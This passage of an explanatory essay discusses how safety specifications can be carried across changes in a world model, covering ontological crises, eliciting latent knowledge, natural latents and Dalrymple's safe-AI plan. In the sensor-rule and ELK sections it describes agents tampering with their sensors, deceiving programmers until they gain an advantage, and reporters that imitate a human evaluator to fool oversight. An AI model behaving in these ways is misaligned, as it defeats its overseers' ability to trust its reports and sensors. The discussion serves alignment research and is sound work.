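A program can then rewrite the old rule in terms of d_near. The weakest sufficient condition keeps the threshold at 1.2 metres, because when a person's nearest part is just under 1.2 metres away, their torso might be within 1.2 metres too. The strongest necessary condition lowers the threshold to 0.5 metres, because the torso is certain to be within 1.2 metres only when the nearest part is closer than 0.5.

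Here the weaker rule is the right one, although safety normally calls for the stricter one. The old rule used 1.2 metres only because the old sensor could not locate the hand, and the new sensor can. The formula does not record this reason, but an engineer can find it in the hazard analysis if the analysis links the rule to the hazard "the tool moves fast near the person" and explains the extra 0.7 metres.

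### Moving old records into a new vocabulary

The engineers also have to convert years of logs and incident reports. Database designers face this problem whenever they reorganise tables, and *Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak, 2010) describes three standard ways to move data along a map between two database layouts. In Spivak's example, the first layout has one table listing three people with their social security numbers and another listing four people with their salaries. The second layout has a single table with both columns.

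Splitting the single table into two is simple, because each of the two gets a copy of the columns it needs. There are two ways to merge the two tables back into one. The "right pushforward" keeps only entries that match in both tables, which leaves two people. The "left pushforward" keeps all seven entries, with a placeholder for each missing number or salary, so two people appear twice.

These options resemble "every part" and "some part". *From IF to BI* (2011) explains the connection, which goes back to the mathematician William Lawvere. For example, a map can send each body part to the person it belongs to. Given the set of parts near the tool, the left pushforward corresponds to the people with some part in that set, and the right pushforward to the people with every part in it. *Quantification in Double-Categorical Database Schemas* (2026) applies the same correspondence to database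 queries.

When engineers combine a camera log of hand distances with a floor-mat log of torso distances, they must choose whether to keep moments that appear in only one log. If they drop them, they lose every moment when something blocked the camera, and an accident investigator may need those moments most. If they keep them, the investigator sees a placeholder wherever the hand distance is missing.

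Copying can also create false data. When a map sends two tables to one, as in the airline example in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), moving data back along the map puts every seat into both Economy and First Class. In the same way, an old log entry of d = 0.8 would become a distance of 0.8 metres to the head, the torso and the hand, even if the person was reaching out. Once someone has chosen the map and the kind of migration, software can carry it out. *Fast Left Kan Extensions Using The Chase* (2022), for instance, computes left pushforwards with a method adapted from database theory, because an earlier algorithm was impractical for large inputs.

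### Version control for specifications

Programmers use version control systems to record changes to their code, and they can "rebase" a change by reapplying it to a newer version of the code. In the draft plan that Dalrymple published as davidad, one such system tracks the causal models and another tracks the models of people's preferences, which "will need to be 'rebased'" when the causal model changes. The draft doesn't explain how. Rebasing a rule is harder than rebasing code because the rebased rule can be free of errors and still mean something nobody intended, as the choice between "some part" and "every part" shows.

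ARIA's programme has treated this as an open research problem. In *Programme Discussion Report*, Dalrymple (2024) considers existing languages for digital twins (detailed computer models of real systems) inadequate for version control of probabilistic models. According to Ammann's 2026 thesis, the new tools should store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects, and merge those objects instead of lines of text. If two changes conflict, the tools should identify the constraint they violate. They should also be able to refuse a change without a valid proof, and should recheck only what a change affects.

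A structured merge tool would catch some errors that a text merge misses. If one engineer removes a variable d while another adds a rule that uses it, the edits may be on different lines, so a text merge would succeed and leave a rule with an undefined symbol. The structured merge tool would report the conflict. But if the first engineer redefines d and keeps the name, the combined specification is well formed, and the tool can detect the problem only if it also stores a description of what d stands for and flags every rule that uses d when that description changes.

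People who maintain large ontologies have more experience with such changes. *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL* (Konev, Ludwig and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three ways to compare versions. A syntactic comparison finds changed text, even if only the order of the statements has changed. A structural comparison finds changes such as a term that has moved in the hierarchy. A logical comparison finds questions whose answers differ between the two versions. There are usually infinitely many such questions, so Konev and colleagues developed a way to summarise them and implemented it in a program, CEX2, which they ran on versions of SNOMED CT and of a cancer ontology. Their algorithms are fast because the logic is simple, and the task is far harder for most ontology languages.

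Critics quoted by Konev and colleagues point out that a logical comparison ignores comments. The statement that d is the distance to the torso is a comment, so a logical comparison of the arm's rule before and after the redefinition shows no difference. *How do Ontology Mappings Change in the Life Sciences?* (2012) notes that a new version of an ontology also affects existing mappings to other ontologies, which people then have to keep adapting.

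### Reviewing the trajectories on which two versions disagree

Reviewers could check a change to a safety specification by looking at trajectories that one version allows and the other forbids, rather than by comparing the two formulas. If the model has finitely many states, a verifier can find these trajectories with an ordinary search. The search needs a model that contains both the old and the new variables and the relations between them.

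Reviewers should examine newly allowed trajectories first, because any loss of safety will be among them. Suppose the engineers replace the torso rule, which has a threshold of 1.2 metres, with the nearest-part rule, which has a threshold of 0.5 metres. The verifier finds a trajectory that the new rule allows but the old one forbade, in which the tool moves at 0.8 metres per second while the person's torso is 0.9 metres away and their hand is 0.8 metres away. Reviewers can accept this trajectory because no part of the body is within 0.5 metres.

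The verifier finds no newly forbidden trajectories, because in the combined model the hand is always at least 0.5 metres away when the torso is 1.2 metres or more away. The engineers can test whether this holds in practice by running both sensors together for a few weeks. If the log shows a torso at 1.25 metres and a hand at 0.45 metres, someone has a longer reach than the model allows, and the old rule was less safe than its proof implied.

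A program can do much of this work, but people have to make several of the decisions:

| Step | A program can | A person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Name the symbols | Check that each has a unit and a recorded meaning | What each one stands for, and whether its meaning has changed |
| Map the vocabulary | Translate rules and logs consistently | Whether d becomes the nearest part, the torso or something else |
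| Merge or remove variables | Compute the strictest and least strict candidates | Which candidate serves the rule's purpose |
| Add assumptions | List some new consequences for old variables | Whether they are true of the real bench |
| Compare versions | Find and group the disagreements | Whether each change is acceptable |
| Prove the new rule | Search for the proof and check it | Whether to change the rule or the controller if the proof fails |

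An AI system could also propose answers in the right-hand column, for example by reading the hazard analysis and suggesting the threshold of 0.5 metres. Someone would still have to approve them, because a proof can be valid even when it rests on a wrong answer. Reviewers could keep each approved or rejected trajectory as a test for later versions, so that an engineer who edits the rule learns at once if the edit reverses an earlier decision.

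The review can miss errors that the two versions share. Both distance rules allow a hot nozzle to touch a wrist slowly, so the comparison never produces that trajectory. The method also depends on a combined model that relates the old variables to the new ones. One line of arithmetic can relate d_torso to d_near because both are distances from the same tool to the same person, but it may be impossible to write such a line if the new model has no category for persons.

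## Carrying a specification into a model with different basic categories

Suppose the engineers replace the robot arm's model with one that divides the space around the bench into small cubes and predicts the density, temperature and motion of the matter in each. The new model predicts better, but it has no category for a person or an arm, so the distance between them, d, is no longer a variable. The rule that limits the tool's speed when d is below 0.5 metres is therefore neither true nor false in any state of the new model.

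This is an example of what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. The paper considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in the agent's model. If the agent adopts a model with different states, the function assigns no numbers to them, so the agent can't compare plans until its goal is translated into the new model.

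In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its model calculates temperature from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them. The region is as warm as before, but the formula that defines the goal no longer applies to anything in the model.

### From a four-cell corridor to a five-cell one

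The proposed solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function. The translation, φ, is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the value of a new state s is

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the old states o.

To find φ, de Blanc compares how the two models behave. Each model has finitely many states, which the agent cannot observe directly. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state after command x, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The method also uses a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps should pass two tests:

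- Translating a new state into the old model, applying a command there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model.
- Translating a new state into the old model and predicting the sensor reading there should also give nearly the same prediction as the new model.

Both tests also apply in the other direction. The mismatch between a true distribution P and an approximation Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). It is 0 if the two are equal and large if Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

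Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in each term for A, apparently by mistake, since the matrices would not multiply.)

In the paper's test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other cells have 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search from random starting values found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

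| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sensors determine how the ends translate. Only old cell 4 produces the reading "right end", so any other translation of new cell 5 would predict the wrong reading. The three middle cells all produce the same sensor reading, so their translation depends on movement. New cell 2 is one step from the left end, like old cell 2, and new cell 4 is one step from the right end, like old cell 3. New cell 3 is two steps from both ends, unlike any old cell. Old cells 2 and 3 fit it equally well, so the probability splits about evenly between them.

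The translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 3, the utilities would have been 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent would have stopped one step short of the right end.

The paper describes the method as ad hoc and meant to open the discussion. It works only for models with finitely many states and is impractical for large ones, since each map between two models with a million states each would have a trillion entries. The sensors and commands must stay the same, and the paper leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to later work. The method therefore doesn't yet cover the paper's own temperature example. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) calls the paper a preliminary attempt and says much work remains on when a model's answers still hold after its variables change.

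By design, the method also ignores the labels on states and uses only the structure of the models. If a mannequin and a motionless person look the same to the sensors and respond the same way to the arm's commands, the formula does not distinguish them.

### Translating a prohibition

Suppose old cell 3 is forbidden because someone works there. New cell 4 is then clearly forbidden, but φ gives new cell 3 a weight of 0.496, and a cell must be either forbidden or allowed. Rounding would allow new cell 3, even though the weight only reflects how well two imperfect translations fit, not the probability that someone works there. A cautious author would forbid every new state that φ links to a forbidden old one, which is the same over-approximation as forbidding every coarse state that might be harmful.

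A prohibition also requires a more complete translation than a goal does. The translated goal could be wrong about most of the corridor and still send the agent to the right end, as long as that end kept the highest value. A translated prohibition has to cover every forbidden state, because a planner may use any state the translation misses.

Goals and rules also fail differently when a category disappears. If nothing in the new model counts as a person, a goal of helping people gives every state the same value, so the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another. The rule "if a person is within 0.5 metres, the tool moves slowly" becomes true in every state, so the arm may always move at full speed. An author can reduce this danger by reversing the rule, so that the tool may move fast only if the space around it is known to be empty. If the new model has no definition of "empty", the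 arm stays slow. The arm then gets less work done, and the reversed rule doesn't help where slowing down is itself dangerous.

The translation could also happen before anyone switches the agent on, as de Blanc proposes. A programmer would write the utility function for one understandable model, and a program would translate it to all the other models the agent might adopt. For a safety rule, this would let reviewers inspect the doubtful states beforehand, though only for models that somebody had anticipated.

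### Rules about sensor readings

An author can avoid the crisis by writing the rule in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning whatever physics the model uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. It considers every computable explanation of its observations and maximises a reward signal. At the bench, the rule could be that the tool moves fast only while the light curtain's signal shows no broken beam. The cube model can evaluate this rule if it predicts that signal.

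The objection is that people care about the world, not the signal. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that agents extremely good at optimising their observations would probably seize control of the observation channel. Punishing such attempts would only give an agent a reason to deceive its programmers until it had a decisive advantage. A capable arm could, for example, hold a lamp in front of the light curtain's receiver. Unlike the wrist sensor described earlier, which had a blind spot, the light curtain would be working, but the arm would have changed its reading.

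The engineers could forbid tampering, but a rule against tampering refers to the curtain and its normal operation. The new model would then need categories for both, which is the original problem. This hardly matters for an arm that cannot reach its own sensors and plans only a second ahead, and a sensor rule is probably the better choice there. The risk grows with the system's ability to influence its sensors.

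### A machine that makes diamonds

Some of the difficulty might come from the vagueness of human concepts. Yudkowsky (2015) sets that aside in *Diamond maximizer* by asking how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. This goal is far simpler than human welfare, yet Yudkowsky considers the problem extremely hard.

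An agent like AIXI could not use the definition directly, because it explains its observations with arbitrary computer programs. A program might predict a webcam's images perfectly without containing any recognisable list of atoms. This is the ontology identification problem, and Soares and Fallenstein ask which kinds of world model make it solvable.

One response is to allow only models made of atoms. The article *ontology identification* describes how this could fail if the programmers knew only classical physics. The simplest atomic universe that fits the results of quantum experiments might contain an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the simulation, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours.

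People went through the same change in physics and could still identify diamonds, which suggests the problem is less severe than the thought experiment implies. Physicists concluded that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. The article accepts this as common sense but offers no formula that would produce it in general. Some cases also need a decision, such as carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, but an author who had never heard of neutrons could not have said whether it should count.

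For ambiguous cases, the article recommends that the agent ask its programmers rather than optimise for a weighted mixture of the possible meanings. In the corridor, the agent would ask about cell 3 instead of using 0.496. But it must also be able to find its programmers in the new model.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* considers a person and an AI system with different models, rather than one agent that changes its model. People care more about things they infer, such as whether a stranger is happy, than about the light that reaches their eyes. Statisticians call these quantities latent variables. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in the AI system's model, correspond to a person's latent variables. The AI system's predictions may be wrong if it uses the person's model, but its own model may not define the things the person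 cares about.

Some latent variables correspond to nothing real. The essay's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. Safety rules can refer to such variables too. A nineteenth-century hospital might have had a rule against letting in miasma, the bad air that many doctors blamed for disease. Nothing in modern medicine corresponds to miasma, although the rule's purpose, preventing infection, still makes sense. When a variable has no counterpart in the new model, a translation procedure should report an error instead of returning the nearest match.

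Today's AI systems understand the word "person" well, so asking one which of the model's variables correspond to it can produce good candidates. Asking is not enough, though, because a verifier needs a definition in those variables, and the AI system may draw the word's boundaries slightly differently than people do.

There may also be no correct translation to find. When ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, doctors and legislators had to decide whether those patients were dead. A better model of the body could inform that decision but could not settle it. A formula that maps one model to another can therefore produce candidate translations, but people have to decide which one they endorse.

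### When features come apart

Heartbeat and brain function always used to stop within minutes of each other, so a definition of death could use either one. A more detailed model or a new situation can separate features that an old concept treated as one, which Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering. Several new definitions then give the same answer in every old case but different answers in new ones.

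If everything human-shaped in the arm's training data was also warm and moved by itself, "person" could refer to shape, warmth, movement or some combination. Under these definitions, a mannequin would be classified differently, and so would a prosthetic hand, which has the right shape and moves but is cold. Armstrong proposes that an AI system look for such conflicts and, when it finds one, become cautious or ask a person. For a prohibition, the arm could slow down if any plausible definition applies. It would lose a little time near mannequins and would protect the prosthetic hand.

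The difficulty is deciding which definitions count as "plausible". The definition "anything human-shaped except the worker who starts on Monday" also fits all the old data. If such definitions count, every new object splinters every concept, so Armstrong considers only simple and natural ones. Someone then has to choose a measure of simplicity. The system also can't detect a disagreement about a feature it doesn't represent. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong describes extending concepts to new situations as central to AI alignment, but concedes that it may be unclear what to do after an extreme change of ontology.

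### Concepts that must carry over

For some concepts, a translation is guaranteed to exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two modellers, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. The theorem uses three conditions:

- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probabilities, P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model).
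- Mediation: a latent variable Λ explains everything that connects the two observations, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to calculate Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Suppose Alice's and Bob's models agree on the observables, and their latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B, both satisfy mediation. Then Alice can guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever Λ_B Bob chooses, if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

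To see why the conditions are sufficient, fix a value of Λ_B. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, both equal Λ_A, so they always equal each other. Two quantities can be independent and always equal only if neither varies, because otherwise knowing one would help predict the other. Each value of Λ_B therefore corresponds to a single value of Λ_A.

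Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as the latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. If Λ_A has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

Their standard example is a gas in equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. Either state is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and once the temperature is known, X₁ gives almost no information about X₂. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. If a quantum model makes the same predictions about the two portions and its variables explain the connection between them, those variables must determine the temperature, even if the model doesn't include atoms. Under these assumptions, de Blanc's temperature goal can be translated.

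The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the recorded side, mostly because some coins are nearly fair. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the recorded side, compared with 1 bit when both sides are equally likely.

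Agreement on observables is hard to achieve because engineers usually replace a model with one that makes different and better predictions. The theorem applies only to the observations on which the two models still agree, and these may not include rare accidents. The theorem also shows that a translation exists but does not identify it, and finding it inside a learned network is a separate problem.

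*A Test Suite for Concepts* calls the existing examples unsatisfactory and too loosely connected to the mathematics. *Condensation* introduces a related theory by Sam Eisenstat. According to *condensation and relevance*, the theory also aims to show that agents who agree on observations, such as instrument readings, will share more abstract concepts under further assumptions.

### Which safety concepts qualify

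The proof of sufficiency needs mediation only from Bob's latent variable. For a safety concept to carry over, it is therefore enough that people can read it from either of two observations, provided that the new model explains the connection between them. These are rough judgements for the bench:

| Concept | Two observations | Can people read it from each one? |
|---|---|---|
| The nozzle's temperature | Two parts of the metal | Yes, if the heat spreads evenly |
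| The tool's speed | Two markers on a rigid tool | Yes, if the tool does not turn |
| A broken bone | X-rays taken a day apart | Usually |
| Consent | A signature and a later conversation | Often not, because fear can produce both |
| Deception | A speaker's words and tone | No, if the speaker lies well |
| The ability to stop the arm | Records of two shifts on which nobody presses the button | No |

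If a quantity carries over to the new model, so does any limit on it. For example, if the new model determines the nozzle's temperature, it also determines whether the nozzle is above T_max. Specifications of the physical harms therefore seem much more likely to carry over than those of consent, deception or loss of control, which depend on what people think or on what would happen if they acted differently.

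The result also depends on what people observe. If someone tests the stop button at the start of every shift, each shift's record shows whether the button worked. As long as a working button rarely fails between tests, either shift's record alone is nearly enough to tell whether people could stop the arm on both shifts. Engineers can therefore make some safety concepts easier to carry into a new model by collecting better evidence about them before replacing the old one.

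## Whether a model written by people avoids the ontology identification problem

Engineers need a translation between models only when the new model's variables differ from the ones they think in. If people write the world model, they can start with variables such as "person", "tool" and "distance", so they don't have to search for these concepts inside a neural network. Dalrymple's plan for safe AI relies heavily on this idea. Whether it works depends on how much of the system people write.

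### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the building's sensors and actuators. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes recent camera images and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

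The video can look good even if the diamond is gone. A thief might have swapped it for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has to take the picture into account to predict the video correctly, so in some sense it has information about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such facts. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a way to fool them all.

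The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator answers honestly by converting the predictor's variables into human concepts. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

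| Situation | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The two reporters give the same answers in every case that people can label, so the labels cannot distinguish them. Preferring simple reporters may not help either. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, finding the diamond among them could be more complicated than imitating a person who watches a video.

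ARC, the research group that published the problem, calls the mapping between an AI system's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. It later offered prizes for solutions, and some entries proposed tests that a human simulator should fail in a recognisable way. In *ELK prize results*, ARC objects that training could produce a disguised human simulator that performs badly on exactly those tests.

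### Research in 2025 and 2026

The problem remains open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what feedback can achieve. In its example, an AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot directly reward correct answers about it.

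They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. They then prove two results about an evaluator who rewards answers that the evaluator believes:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the system can learn the pattern, every system that performs optimally will reproduce the mistakes.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the training may still produce a simulator of the evaluator. This holds for any training method that has no preference between equally capable systems.

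The result for a perfect evaluator means that training cannot guarantee an honest system, though an honest system could still be the likely outcome. The result covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the inside of the network. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers use the same variables. They note that without this assumption, it is hard even to define an honest answer about a variable that the system's own model lacks.

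*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a linear translation from an AI model's features to a person's. If such a translation exists, people can determine it from cases they understand, provided those cases are varied enough, much as two points determine a straight line. But people can't tell from those cases whether the translation stays linear in harder ones.

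*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. After training, people ask the model for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. This may well improve answers, but the training includes no ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly.

### The case for writing the model

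SmartVault needs no reporter if people write its model. Suppose they define a variable g, "the diamond is on the pedestal", and write down how people and machines can move the diamond. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond, g becomes false in the model, whatever the camera shows. The specification can refer to g directly, just as the robot arm's rule refers to d.

Writing the model by hand works only if the model predicts what the plan would do. ELK researchers have looked for a method that would work with the best predictor that training can find, even if its concepts are unfamiliar. If that predictor is much better than any model people can write, developers who insist on readable variables will fall behind those who don't. Christiano and colleagues worry that the incentives to build such systems may be strong.

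Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that it is feasible to train a purely descriptive and predictive world model that a group of people fully understands, in the way that people understand existing science. The model must also be accurate enough for an AI system to use it to end the "acute risk period", the time in which somebody might deploy an AI system that causes a catastrophe.

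The hypothesis refers to training, so people don't have to write every equation. AI systems may propose equations, as long as people understand the result. Dalrymple finds this much more plausible than eliciting latent knowledge from a network trained end to end. The two approaches still share some research questions, such as where human concepts and learned ones differ.

Dalrymple argues that ELK has to deal with whatever training produces, whereas a modeller can discard the parts that nobody understands. Dalrymple expects this to work for world models but not for policies. For example, the rules of Go are simple, but the best policies for playing it are far beyond human understanding. A verifier can still check such a policy against a model that people understand.

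A model that people write in their own concepts shares those concepts from the start. The essay *core assumptions of elk* suggests that this is another advantage. It argues that ELK is solvable only if the predictor's concepts overlap with people's, and that tracking the same object may not be enough. For example, two systems could both track the footballer Lionel Messi, one with a GPS device and the other by inferring his location from news about matches.

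Such a model would need several levels of detail. In the discussion of Dalrymple's post, another participant summarised part of the plan using the task of putting two strawberries on a plate. The strawberries must be identical down to their cells, but not necessarily their molecules. In this summary, people first make a "herculean effort" to build a model that reaches from quantum chemistry to strawberries and plates. They treat it as a set of models, which they hope includes one close to reality. A proof then has to show that, in every model in the set, the policy very probably puts the strawberries on the plate and has no other high-level effect. The hope is that the harm from any harmful policy would appear in at least one of these models at the level of ordinary objects.

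People must also define the links between levels, such as which arrangements of molecules count as a strawberry. This is ontology identification done by hand. It is easier than searching a neural network for concepts because people chose the concepts at both levels, but they can still define a link wrongly.

### Estimating the state from sensors

A written model describes how states change, but a controller also needs the present state. The arm's model may have a variable for the distance to a person's hand, while the camera supplies only pixels. Dalrymple assigns the task of inferring the state from sensor data to a large ensemble of state estimators, and another component combines their outputs.

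Suppose engineers train the estimators on images that people have labelled. In 2% of the images, a large part hides a hand and the labellers wrongly write "no hand within reach". An estimator that reproduces the labels scores 100%, while one that always gives the true answer scores 98%. Training therefore favours copying the mistakes, as Friedl and colleagues' result would predict. Ten estimators trained on the same labels could all agree on the same wrong answer.

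This is a weaker form of the problem in the vault. Engineers know what they want to measure and can often measure it another way, for instance by having volunteers wear a tracking glove, and then correct the labels. If nobody has an independent measurement, as with the toxicity of a new substance, the estimator has the same problem as the reporter.

Dalrymple adds in a footnote that checking a policy against the whole world model already rules out tampering with sensors. This is true only if the model describes the sensors and the ways to interfere with them, such as holding the lamp in front of the light curtain.

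### Predicates that a network learns

In a model written by people, a network's weights may still be the only definition of a predicate such as "injury", and the ontology identification problem then returns in full. Doctors can label familiar injuries, but the rule may also have to cover slow nerve damage from a new solvent. One network might learn to recognise injuries, and another might learn what a doctor would say after a brief examination. Both could match every label and still disagree about the solvent. People writing a model can avoid this wherever a measurable threshold exists, such as a limit on force, but not every harm has one.

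Engineers would like a guarantee that a learned predicate never calls a harmful state safe. One response to the ELK report examines what such a guarantee would imply. Let E be a set of cases that people can label perfectly. Suppose an automatic method, given labels from E and a suitable predictor, always finds a predicate with two properties:

- It never answers "safe" when the true answer is "harmful".
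- It answers "safe" for at least one case outside E.

Every new "safe" answer is correct, so engineers can add these cases to E and run the method again. If they can always find another suitable predictor, the process can stop only when it classifies every case correctly. A small set of labels for ordinary cases would then determine how to apply the concept in situations nobody had imagined.

How a concept extends to new cases often depends on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its exact mirror image. The dog's organs would all work, but it would starve because its body could not use food made of ordinary molecules. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Labels for ordinary dogs and diamonds don't show why the same change matters for one and not the other.

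The argument does not prove that such a method is impossible, as its proponents acknowledge. It also requires a perfect guarantee, because if each round has a 1% chance of adding a wrong case, the chance that 100 rounds add none is only about 37%. Critics replied that a predicate could return "unclear" in doubtful cases, and a planner could then keep to the clear ones. That would be enough for many tasks. But somebody who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would probably have judged the dog clearly healthy.

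### Parts of the model that AI writes

In Dalrymple's plan, AI "modellers" draft a large world model and people review the drafts, much as programmers review code. Some modellers search for trajectories that the current model allows but people would find very surprising, since these may reveal mistakes.

The variables of such a model are written in readable text, so nobody has to locate them in a network. But the text may describe the world incorrectly. This is a different problem from ontology identification, and researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems handle part of it.

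*PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns plain-language descriptions into formal models. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the constants, variables and actions, along with the conditions for each action. It also adds conditions that the description leaves out, such as a car needing fuel before it can drive. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes the formal model as code for PAT, a verification program. The user supplies properties to check and the expected result for each. If a result differs, the system uses PAT's counterexample to revise the model, up to five times.

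Zuo and colleagues tested this on 40 systems with 133 properties in total:

| Method | Systems with every expected result |
|---|---|
| One AI model writes the code directly | 37.5% to 52.5% |
| PAT-Agent before any repair | 75% |
| PAT-Agent after up to five repairs | 100% |

Twenty people with a background in computer science also did four modelling tasks. The models built with PAT-Agent gave the right result for 97% of the reference properties, compared with 66% for models built by people who could use anything else, including other AI tools.

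One of the 40 systems was a car that should never drive off without its driver. PAT found a sequence in which the owner starts the engine, gets out, and the car drives away. The suggested repair is to allow "start driving" only when the owner is inside. This repair makes sense for a design, because the manufacturer can build the car that way.

For a world model, the same kind of repair can be dangerous. Suppose the verifier finds a trajectory in which a person's hand moves towards the tool at 2 metres per second and touches it while the tool is moving fast. An automatic repair might limit hands in the model to 1.6 metres per second. Every result would then match the engineer's expectations, but real hands would still move at 2 metres per second. The 100% in the table measures agreement with users' expectations, which may be wrong for a world model. Engineers should correct a world model only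 against measurements. If a safety property fails in an accurate model, they have to change the controller.

The two AI models in this test are old by late-2026 standards, and many of the 40 systems are textbook examples. Newer AI models would probably need fewer repairs, but a higher score would still measure the same thing.

The ELK problem returns if reviewers can't follow the text of the world model. Suppose an AI modeller adds a variable called q17, which improves the predictions, and explains it in a paragraph. The explanation may describe what q17 tracks (the direct translator), or it may merely be one that reviewers find convincing (the human simulator). Dalrymple warns that reading a language model's output is no substitute for understanding the formal text, because the output is often untruthful. Reviewers can avoid this problem by rejecting every variable they don't understand,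 but the world model may then predict less well.

### A planner with finer concepts

Even if people understand every variable in the written model, the AI system that searches for plans may represent things the model omits. Suppose the system has learned from chemistry texts that vapour from a glue damages nerves, but the model has no variable for vapour. The verifier could then approve a plan that fills a room with the vapour.

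Dalrymple's design reduces this risk by making the written model the central planner's only source of information. A planner trained this way could release vapour by accident but not deliberately. But *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, says that pretrained language models would supply the first ideas for plans. These language models have learned about vapour and much else from other sources.

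A capable planner might also infer facts that the people who wrote the model missed. In the discussion of Dalrymple's post, a commenter who appears to be Dalrymple accepts that an AI system might deduce from people's best theory how the real dynamics must differ from it, but expects few such deductions to be possible because existing data leave most questions about unknown physics unsettled. This is somewhat reassuring about undiscovered physics, but Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips, exploited known physics that programmers' models had left out.

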